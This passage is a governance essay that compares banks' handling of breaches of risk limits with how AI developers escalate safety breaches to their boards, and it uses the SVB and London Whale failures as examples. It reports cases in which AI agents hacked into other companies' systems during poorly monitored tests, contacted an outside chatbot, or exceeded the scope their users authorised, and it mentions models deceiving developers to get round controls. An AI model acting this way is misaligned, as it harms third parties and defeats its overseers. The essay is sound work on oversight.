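AI developers can also fail at the first step, noticing the breach, as Anthropic did when it based its February 2026 risk grade on biological weapons filters that were not running on contractors' conversations. Nobody can escalate a breach they haven't noticed, and developers have fewer established measures than banks for detecting one.

At OpenAI, a safety concern about a new model goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, the staff panel that makes recommendations under the Preparedness Framework. The company's leaders appoint the panel's members. The chief executive may decide without waiting for the group, so its members cannot block a release by failing to agree.

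The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until they were satisfied. The committee can also review decisions and require reports from management. Directors can use these powers only if they know something is wrong, but the framework apparently contains no list of events, such as a failed safeguard or an attack by an agent, that management must report to the committee within a set time. The framework also deals mainly with decisions on new models, whereas a breach can happen during an ordinary test.

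OpenAI employees can report suspected violations of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns. OpenAI promises to investigate these reports and take proportionate action if they prove correct.

At Anthropic, staff report suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, they could do so anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. The officer was to update the board regularly on substantial cases and trends. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors instead.

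That last provision matters because the officer helps approve Risk Reports and deployment decisions. A complaint that Anthropic should not have deployed a model is therefore partly a complaint about the officer. If Anthropic reads "conduct" narrowly, as personal wrongdoing, the complaint goes to the officer who helped approve the decision. A safer rule would send a complaint straight to a director whenever the officer had signed off on the matter.

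The Long-Term Benefit Trust receives regular briefings and can call for an outside review, so it can learn about problems that the board has neglected. But the briefings are of limited help in an emergency, because a breach could begin and end between two of them.

### Which steps have a deadline

The developers set their most precise deadlines for engineers. OpenAI, for example, has two 30-minute targets for raising an alert and pausing the work. Few of the later steps, which involve executives and directors, have a specific deadline.

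Legislators have filled some of the gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give certain employees who work on safety an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The company must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit from January 2027. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to send a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

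| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: raise an alert on worrying activity | 30 minutes (target) |
| OpenAI: pause the work if staff cannot rule out a serious problem | A further 30 minutes |
| OpenAI: tell the Safety and Security Committee about a breach | No published deadline |
| Anthropic: tell the board about substantial violations of its policy | "Regularly" (2024 version) |
| California: share anonymous safety reports with directors | At least every quarter |
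| California: tell the state about a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU code: first report on a serious incident | 2 to 15 days |

A developer can therefore have a legal duty to inform a government within days without an equally clear duty to inform its own board. In practice, executives would probably tell directors before writing to a regulator, if only to avoid embarrassment. But these laws cover only incidents that meet their definitions. Under California's law, a model escaping control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, the incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An agent that broke into another company's computers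 during a badly isolated test might not qualify. The board would still want to hear about it, so it cannot simply adopt the legal definition.

### Three incidents in 2026

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* mentions, as background to the White House agreement, that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. These disclosures show how long news of a breach can take to spread.

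OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible and move to contain them until 20 July, four days after the attack became public.

Anthropic's case took longer. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The company found the breaches by reviewing its records, so there was no alert to escalate when the first one occurred.

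OpenAI did better in September, when a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. Although staff were slow to stop the run, someone was examining the alert within 18 minutes, and OpenAI disclosed the incident within five days.

| | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Anthropic, three organisations | OpenAI, outside chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised act | By 11 July | From April | 20 September |
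| Company learned of it | 20 July | In a later review | Within 18 minutes |
| Public learned of it | 16 July, from the victim | 30 July, from Anthropic | By 25 September, from OpenAI |
| Board learned of it | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

The last row matters most for escalation. Neither company has published when its directors first heard, who told them, or whether they had to decide anything. OpenAI's later pauses in training suggest that the matter reached the top of the company, but a chief executive could order a pause without the board. Directors at both companies may have heard within hours, or at the same time as the press.

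In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's board could hardly have learned who was behind the attack before 20 July, because the staff did not know either. It could have learned earlier that the evaluations were running without monitors for misaligned behaviour. If OpenAI had had a limit on unmonitored activity, like the one at the fictional developer Fernhill, the lack of monitors could have been a breach from the day the evaluations began, before any agent had done anything wrong. Banks escalate breaches as well as losses because a breach can reveal a weak control while there is still time to fix it.

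These cases also point to a step missing from the banking procedure, which is notifying the victim. A bank that exceeds a trading limit mainly endangers itself, so it tells its board and its supervisor. When an agent breaks into someone else's computers, the owners need to know first because they may be able to shut it out. A developer's procedure should therefore require notice to the owners, with a shorter deadline than for notice to the board.

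### The White House Accord

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* outlines how developers can escalate issues to their boards. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and that the one-page agreement is not legally enforceable.

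The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. Each company agrees to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
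3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors in the other layers, and ensures that problems are fixed.

The fourth layer is the most relevant to escalation because it lets directors hear from both the people who run the controls and those who check them. Executives would find it harder to soften bad news if the outside auditor also reported to the same committee. At Credit Suisse, warnings had to go through senior managers, who did not pass them on to the board.

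However, the Accord leaves out most of what makes a bank's procedure work. None of its four layers includes a reporting deadline, a way to grade severity or a duty to notify the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also lacks a common testing method and a common auditor. A company could comply by sending its committee one long report a year.

On 3 December the White House met the companies again and announced some dates. Reuters quotes the White House statement, as does *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Some of the promises are worded more strongly than others.

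| Date | Milestone | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

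The wording is weakest on the board committee, the only body in the arrangement that could overrule management. The order of the dates is also slightly awkward, since companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check, though this could be useful if the auditors help to improve the standards. Because the standards are still unwritten, companies could easily include reporting deadlines in them.

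Some experts doubt that any of this will change much. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that companies already do some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. But Shri Narayanan, also at the University of Southern California, saw the Accord as a balance between innovation and regulation.

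The critics' point has some merit for escalation. Banks follow their procedures partly because a supervisor will ask to see them, and the Accord has no supervisor. The president spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise, but AP's account doesn't mention any power to demand a company's breach reports. The Accord does leave open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

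### What internal audit would add

A board that receives three breach reports in a quarter cannot tell from them whether other breaches went unreported. Internal auditors are the people inside a bank who can find out. The FSB asks them to check whether staff identify, escalate and report breaches properly, and to tell the board about serious faults in the system.

To do this at an AI developer, auditors would start from the raw records and work upwards. They might randomly select 60 alerts that staff had closed as harmless and reassess each one. If all 60 decisions were right, the rule for clean tests in the previous section gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of wrongly closed alerts. This sample would reveal a habit of wrongly dismissing alerts but could easily miss one disastrous mistake, so the auditors should also read every closed alert that involved an outside system. For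 the breaches that staff did report, the auditors would compare the time of the alert with the time each person up to the board received notice.

The people who check controls should not repair the problems they find, because they would later have to assess their own repairs. The Accord is unclear about this. Its second layer makes one internal team responsible for checking that controls work and for ensuring that staff fix any problems. That is acceptable if the team only follows up on repairs that others make. If it designs or carries out the repairs itself, the company will still need somebody independent to audit the team.

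Anthropic's outside review of its compliance with its own policy serves part of this purpose, but it happens only about once a year. The Archegos breaches began, grew and ended in a default within roughly that time. Internal auditors could check every month and would know where to find the records, though outsiders are freer to report unwelcome findings. The FSB suggests that internal auditors consider bringing in third-party expertise, which an AI developer's auditors would probably need for the technical work.

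Internal audit has also failed in the past. Credit Suisse's internal auditors examined the Malachite loss in 2020 and found that, among other causes, nobody had acted on warnings and deposits had not risen with the risk. The bank carried out a number of the remedies, but at the same time Archegos was making several of the same weaknesses worse. Audit findings that have no owner and no deadline can go unresolved, just like the breaches they describe.

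### Delay and overload

Engineers might object that they shouldn't be drafting a memo to directors during an emergency, such as an agent copying files from a hospital, because it would slow their response. Executives might add that a large developer has so many alerts that a board receiving all of them would soon stop reading them.

The Archegos case partly supports the second objection. Senior managers at the bank told investigators that they received so many reports and had so many jobs that they struggled to take everything in. Archegos had also been on a regular list of clients over their limits for much of 2020, and people pay less attention to a name they see on every list.

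The usual answer is to grade breaches, so that most of them never need a director's attention on the day. Fernhill might use three grades:

| Grade | Example | Immediate action | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Unmonitored activity reaches 0.6% for a day, against a limit of 0.5% | The owner of the limit corrects it | Chief risk officer the same day; board in a quarterly count |
| Serious | A drill to stop an agent takes 90 minutes, against a limit of 60 | The owner suspends the riskiest work that depends on that control | Chief executive and chief risk officer within 4 hours; chair of the board's risk committee within 2 days |
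| Critical | An agent attacks an outside system | Whoever is on duty stops it | Victim and chief risk officer within 1 hour; committee chair within 12 hours; authorities within 24 hours |

Suppose Fernhill has 500 breaches a year, of which 450 are minor, 45 serious and 5 critical. The committee's chair would receive 50 individual notices, about one a week, which a conscientious director can read. The full board would see the other 450 as totals, and if one team had most of them, it could ask why.

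Grading gives managers a reason to call a serious breach minor, especially before a release. Auditors can catch some of this afterwards, but a simpler protection is to raise the grade automatically as a breach gets older. If Fernhill sent any breach still open after 30 days to the chief executive, and after 60 days to the board, escalation would not depend on someone deciding to report it. Under the same rule at Credit Suisse, the breach of April 2020 would have reached the board by the end of June, almost nine months before the default. Directors might have accepted the managers' reassurances, as the committee did, but they would have had time to ask for a larger deposit while Archegos could still pay one.

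The objection about speed is a good reason to separate stopping from reporting. The person on duty should be able to stop a run without permission and tell senior people afterwards. This requires the company to accept many false alarms. If one alert in 50 is real and each stop wastes $100,000 of computing time, Fernhill spends about $5 million on stops for every real incident it interrupts. That is well worth the money if a real incident would do $50 million of damage on average, but not if it would do $500,000. The board can approve this expense in advance so that an engineer working at night does not have to worry about who will pay for it.

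OpenAI's September run shows why the authority to stop a run has to be explicit. Staff had the alert and still hesitated. A rule requiring the person on duty to stop the run if still in doubt after a set time would have settled what to do. The rule could also protect staff from criticism for a stop that later proves unnecessary.

Stopping first is sometimes dangerous. A public model may by then be helping hospital staff or defending a company's network, and switching it off could do more harm than a suspected fault. Fernhill could prepare smaller steps for those services, such as removing the model's access to certain tools or moving customers to an older version, and let staff use them at once. A complete shutdown would need approval from a senior executive, so staff must be able to reach one at any hour.

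## Overrides, waivers and changes to the limits

A manager with authority over a breach can reduce the risk, or can keep the breach out of the next report without reducing the risk, for example by waiving the limit. The second option is often quicker and cheaper, so the board needs to know which one its managers chose.

### Five responses to one breach

The small bank's property loans are still $1 million over their $12 million limit. Its managers could respond in five ways:

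- **Reduce the risk.** The bank stops new property lending until repayments bring the estimate down to $12 million.
- **Grant a waiver.** The bank lets the property unit run up to $1 million over its limit until 30 June, because a large borrower is due to repay in May.
- **Override the limit.** The chief executive approves one more loan for an important customer, although it takes the estimate to $13.5 million.
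- **Raise the limit.** The bank moves the property limit to $14 million and cuts the limits for mortgages and trading by $1 million each, so the total stays at $20 million.
- **Change the measurement.** Staff decide that property prices would fall by a quarter in a very bad year instead of a third, and the estimate drops to $10 million.

| Response | Estimated loss ($ million) | Limit ($ million) | Still over the limit? | Change in the loans |
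|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk | 12 | 12 | No | Fewer |
| Waiver | 13 | 12 | Yes, with permission until 30 June | None |
| Override | 13.5 | 12 | Yes | More |
| Raise the limit | 13 | 14 | No | None |
| Change the measurement | 10 | 12 | No | None |

Only the first response makes the bank safer. The last two are the easiest to abuse because they remove the breach from the report without changing any loans. They can still be right, for example if the bank was half its present size when it set the $12 million limit, or if it took its assumption about prices from a country with a much more volatile property market.

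### When an exception is legitimate

Someone who would profit from an override or a limit change should not decide on it. At the small bank, the executives may move $2 million of limits between units, but only the board may raise the $20 million total. A property manager whose bonus depends on new loans should have no vote on either decision. If the chief risk officer disagrees with an override, the objection should go to the board in writing.

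Managers should write down their reasons for an override, waiver or limit change before it takes effect, because afterwards they can choose reasons that fit what happened. For example, if a lender waives a limit and records that it expects the borrower to repay in May, anyone can check that prediction in June.

Exceptions also need an end date, because a waiver without one effectively raises the limit without a vote. An override should apply to a single decision, such as one loan or one launch. The fictional developer Fernhill might let its chief executive renew a waiver once and require a board vote for any further renewal.

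Independent challenge matters most when staff change how they measure a risk, because the change looks technical and few directors can judge it. Staff can run the old and new methods side by side for several months, and they should ask the board whether the limit still represents the same amount of risk. If the new method lowers the estimate from $13 million to $10 million, lowering the $12 million limit in the same proportion would bring it to about $9.2 million, and the loans would still breach it. The board may decide that the old method was too harsh and keep the limit at $12 million, but it would then know that it was allowing more lending.

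Past changes to how a developer measures risk offer a rough check for bias. If honest improvements are as likely to raise the measured risk as to lower it, five in a row would all lower it only about 3% of the time. A longer run of changes that all lower it would justify a closer look at who proposed them.

Fernhill could add a rule that a looser limit never applies to a model whose results are already known. Suppose a new model attacks outside systems in 6% of test runs, against a limit of 5%, and the directors come to think that 5% was too strict. They could raise the limit for the next model, but they could launch the current one only through an open override. A harmless model could still launch, but the directors would have to vote for it knowing that it had exceeded its limit.

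The override process also depends on teams asking for approval. If a product team launches a model without seeking approval, it has bypassed the decision, and Fernhill should treat that as a breach even if the launch harms nobody. A technical lock could help by making Fernhill's servers reject outside traffic to a model until the chief risk officer's staff have entered an approval. Any partner company that holds a copy of the model would need the same lock, since it could otherwise launch the model itself.

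### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The bank, which served mainly technology and life-science companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as deposits grew, and it invested most of those deposits in long-term bonds and similar securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their money. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

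Those limits applied to the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. Staff estimate how far this value would fall if interest rates jumped, and the estimate depends heavily on how long they expect depositors to stay. To illustrate, a hypothetical bank owns $100 billion of bonds and owes depositors $90 billion, so its economic value is $10 billion. The bonds have a duration of six years, so they lose about 6% of their value when rates rise by one percentage point.

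Deposits have a duration too. If customers leave their money in low-interest accounts for years after rates rise, the bank keeps its cheap funding, which offsets part of the loss on the bonds.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds ($ billion) | Offset from deposits ($ billion) | Fall in economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 (42%) |
| 4 years | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 (24%) |

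If the limit were a 30% fall, the bank could end its breach by assuming four years instead of two, without selling a bond.

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank lowered a measured risk by changing a model, as JPMorgan had in 2012. The bank changed its model to assume that deposits would stay longer. A chart from the bank's documents, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company), shows the measure over its limits for most of the time from September 2020 to October 2022. The bank justified the new assumption with a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve found this support poor because many of the deposits were new, the bank had little historical data, its customers were unusual, and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner.

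In the same year that the bank changed the assumption, its interest-rate simulations predicted that its interest income would rise, but it fell. This makes it less likely that the managers were correcting an error, because a better model should forecast better. The new assumption brought the bank back within its limit only temporarily.

Meanwhile the bank was adding risk. Between March and July 2022 it removed all its hedges, contracts that protected it against rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) called the complete removal a significant error. Losses on securities that the bank still held grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later.

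The full board had little chance of noticing the breaches. Its risk appetite statement contained only one interest-rate measure, the effect of a gradual fall in rates on income over a year, but the real danger to the bank was a rise. The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. The bank's policy had no reporting requirement for prolonged breaches, and nobody appeared to have reviewed the limits since at least 2018.

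The bank treated a shortage of cash similarly. Its stress test in August 2022 showed that it would be roughly $18 billion short after 30 days of a crisis. In October it changed two assumptions, one of which cut the amount it needed by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion, though it also took some steps to increase its borrowing. The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers made the changes, but considered them the wrong way to get back within a limit.

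The people who should have challenged these decisions were too weak or too slow. The risk team worked with the business more than it questioned the business's decisions. Internal auditors had reported incorrect data and poor control of the interest-rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get these problems fixed. Supervisors saw the breaches in three successive annual examinations, and the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* cites an internal report on the last quarter of 2021 that also mentioned them. Supervisors still rated the bank satisfactory on interest-rate risk and postponed a fuller examination to the third quarter of 2023, by which time the bank had failed.

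In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, sued 17 former SVB executives and directors, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The FDIC alleges that they ignored repeated breaches and, according to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, that the officers changed the deposit assumptions when they should have changed the investments. In February 2026 a judge ruled that the court may hold the former officers to a standard of ordinary negligence, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) reports. California law protects directors more strongly. Managers who approve a convenient new assumption may therefore have to defend it personally.

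### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, in banking terms raised a limit by dropping that general commitment and keeping a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations.

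In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons besides its argument that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, some future safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

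Anthropic says it considered defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, describe another argument for the change. A company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit that the model has crossed it, so its published assessments may understate the danger.

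The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal Effective Altruism Forum post defending the rewrite, stresses that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that readers easily got the impression of a binding promise. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

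Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without copying the new reports. They think Anthropic could have offset some of this with little effort, for instance by requiring board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

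Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an open revision to a promise that the company would break or use the exception to avoid. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they value the new Risk Reports.

A fixed list that requires a safeguard is a poor plan if the safeguard is impossible to build. But the company had promised to stop if it could not build the safeguard. The rewrite therefore seems to have corrected one part of the policy and loosened another.

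Anthropic made the change before the stricter requirements applied, whereas Silicon Valley Bank changed its model while in breach. How much credit Anthropic deserves for this depends on how close the requirements were. If its internal forecasts in late 2025 showed the next threshold was years away, it was repairing a rule with little immediate effect. If they showed the threshold was a few months away, it removed a limit shortly before it would have had to comply. For the next year or two, Anthropic could also publish what the old policy would have required for each new model, so that outsiders could see what the change had allowed.

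The process met some of the conditions for a legitimate exception. The board had to approve the new version, and the company published its reasons on the day of the change. But the change has no expiry date, and no outsider had to approve it. Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but not for version 3.0, the most important one, so readers had to work out what changed themselves.

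### Clauses that depend on competitors

A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards when a competitor behaves badly works like a waiver written in advance. The competitor, which has no duty to the company's board or to the public, controls when the waiver takes effect.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

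The requirement to announce the change is valuable because a secret exception is much harder to challenge. Staying ahead of the competitor is a weak condition by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of attacks and the competitor's blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be ahead. Most of the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. The clause would be closer to a proper waiver if it expired after, say, 90 days unless the board renewed it, and if an outside assessor had to confirm that the competitor's model was as dangerous as OpenAI claimed.

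Anthropic's February rewrite reversed the default for future safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that under the old exception, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements could lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic always knew what its competitors were doing. When it does not know, the new default leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old one did. Anthropic admits that it often will not have enough information to tell which situation applies.

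Another clause, in Anthropic's policy, can only raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not promise to delay a model while it does so. Unlike OpenAI's exception, which can only spread weaker standards, this clause could spread one company's improvement to others if several developers adopted it.

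### New thresholds for AI research and biological weapons

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The threshold for automated AI research changed most.

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | First level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Second level: a model can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
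| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause |

The February rewrite removed the first level, at which Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. That same month, the company said it was getting harder to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automated research. Of all the 2026 changes, this looks most like loosening a limit that was about to apply. Anthropic may still make a similar argument in its Risk Reports, but it no longer promises to.

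By July, "doubling" had a demanding definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate of progress would mean making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

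The July version also settled how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut progress to half its usual pace, and AI tools triple that reduced pace. Progress then runs at one and a half times its usual pace, so the models have not crossed this part of the threshold, even though they have tripled the speed of research.

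Anthropic argues that a steady overall pace suggests the trend will continue rather than accelerate out of control. This makes sense if the danger is that society has too little time to adapt, but is less convincing if AI systems might do most of the research and leave people unable to check it, because that can happen at any speed. The alternative test, replacing all the research staff, partly addresses this second danger, but only after automation has gone very far. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define. It could show whether the new wording is more accurate or only more permissive by applying every definition since 2025 to the same models and publishing the results.

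The May change made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons stricter in one respect and looser in another. The February wording covered models that significantly help a team to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new wording also covers weapons only as destructive as COVID-19, but it requires more than significant help, because the model must be able to replace a scarce specialist through the whole process. Anthropic describes the revision as a better match for the threat that concerns it. A model that significantly helps such a team, but leaves it needing a specialist for one difficult step, may have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic's test results could show whether any of its models was in that position in May.

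One of the smaller updates made independent challenge easier by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. In July, however, Anthropic stopped sharing completely unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, because it was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. Those reasons are sensible, but the change makes independent challenge harder because fewer people can notice when a published report omits something important.

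### OpenAI's rewrite and the standards that held

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, just as its Astra model seemed to be reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The timing invites comparison with Silicon Valley Bank. OpenAI says that most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

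The Hugging Face attack supports this explanation, since it began in a test and not with a decision to release a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left its monitoring off because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI also tightened its controls before it changed the text, making the new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs even though this takes extra computing power. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, removed protections while it changed its assumptions.

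A later rewrite could still loosen the rule that Astra was about to trigger, either by moving the Critical threshold above Astra's abilities or by letting development continue while staff build the safeguards. If the rewrite still requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and adds rules for tests and training, it will have corrected a gap. OpenAI did apply the old label in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which named Astra the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, according to AFP, in a version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

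OpenAI also stopped work several times in 2026. In August it paused work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, suspended about two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for products, and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The company found that a model might have crossed a threshold and held back until it had better protections, which is roughly how a threshold should work.

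In September OpenAI went further after a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. It paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reports that the company would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. That condition would be stronger if it included a number, such as a maximum share of unmonitored activity, because managers under pressure to restart can become confident too quickly.

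Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. Shelving a release it had wanted is better evidence that OpenAI has a working standard than any policy wording. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the company was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack.

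OpenAI has published no limit for this kind of behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether earlier models would have passed. If it published the scores and pass marks for that model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the tests that stopped the October release, readers could see whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

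## What the records would show a supervisor

OpenAI has not published the test scores that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but a supervisor could ask for them, along with the company's record of every breach, waiver and override. Bank examiners have received such records for years but have not always used them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on a set of trades after its examiners had received reports that the traders were breaching their limits.

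### The London Whale

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London traders built very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Competitors called one trader the London Whale.

A task force of the bank's managers and a US Senate subcommittee then carried out separate investigations, and the subcommittee reported in March 2013. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes the office's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter of 2012 as poor, and says that scrutiny had not kept pace with the growing complexity of the office's business.

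The London office broke its risk rules 330 times in the first four months of 2012, or almost three times a day, according to *I Can't Keep This Going*, a Mother Jones article on the Senate investigation.

The office's limit on value at risk was $95 million, and by late January the measured figure had reached $132 million. The bank then switched to a new model, and the figure fell overnight to $66 million, although the positions were no safer. The office went from being $37 million over its limit to $29 million under it. If the ratio between the two models stayed the same, the traders could reach about $190 million on the old model, twice their limit, before recording a breach.

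Part of the fall was due to a mistake. The task force found that staff ran the new model on spreadsheets and copied in figures by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when its designer had meant to divide by their average, which halved the result.

Staff also had other warnings. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report, describes another risk model that indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, close to the actual loss. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". By February another group of measures had reached about 270% of its limit. Ina Drew, who ran the office, wrote that she had no memory of the limit and agreed to raise it.

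Dawn reported that Senate investigators found the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, had known of both the breaches and the change of model but raised no concerns at the time. OCC officials told the senators that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier. The bank probably encouraged this by calling the portfolio a hedge, meaning that it reduced the bank's overall risk, since an examiner with hundreds of reports to read has little reason to start with a hedge. Senator John McCain, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the bank was really trading on its own account.

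An OCC spokesman later acknowledged shortcomings in the agency's supervision. In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase entered into consent orders with the OCC and the Federal Reserve, which are formal agreements to fix its controls. The bank told investors that many of the required steps matched what its own investigators had recommended.

Breach reports are useful to a supervisor only if its staff read them and ask questions, and the form of the report affects how likely that is. An examiner who saw a value at risk of $66 million beside a limit of $95 million would probably have moved on. If the next column had shown the old model's figure of $132 million, the examiner would have had an obvious question to ask.

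### A register for an AI developer

Fernhill, the fictional developer, could record its breaches, waivers and overrides in a single register. The entry below is for a new model that attacked outside systems in 6% of test runs, above the limit of 5%.

| Field | Fernhill's entry | What a supervisor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and version | Out-of-scope attacks, 5%, version 2 | Whether the limit changed near the time of the breach |
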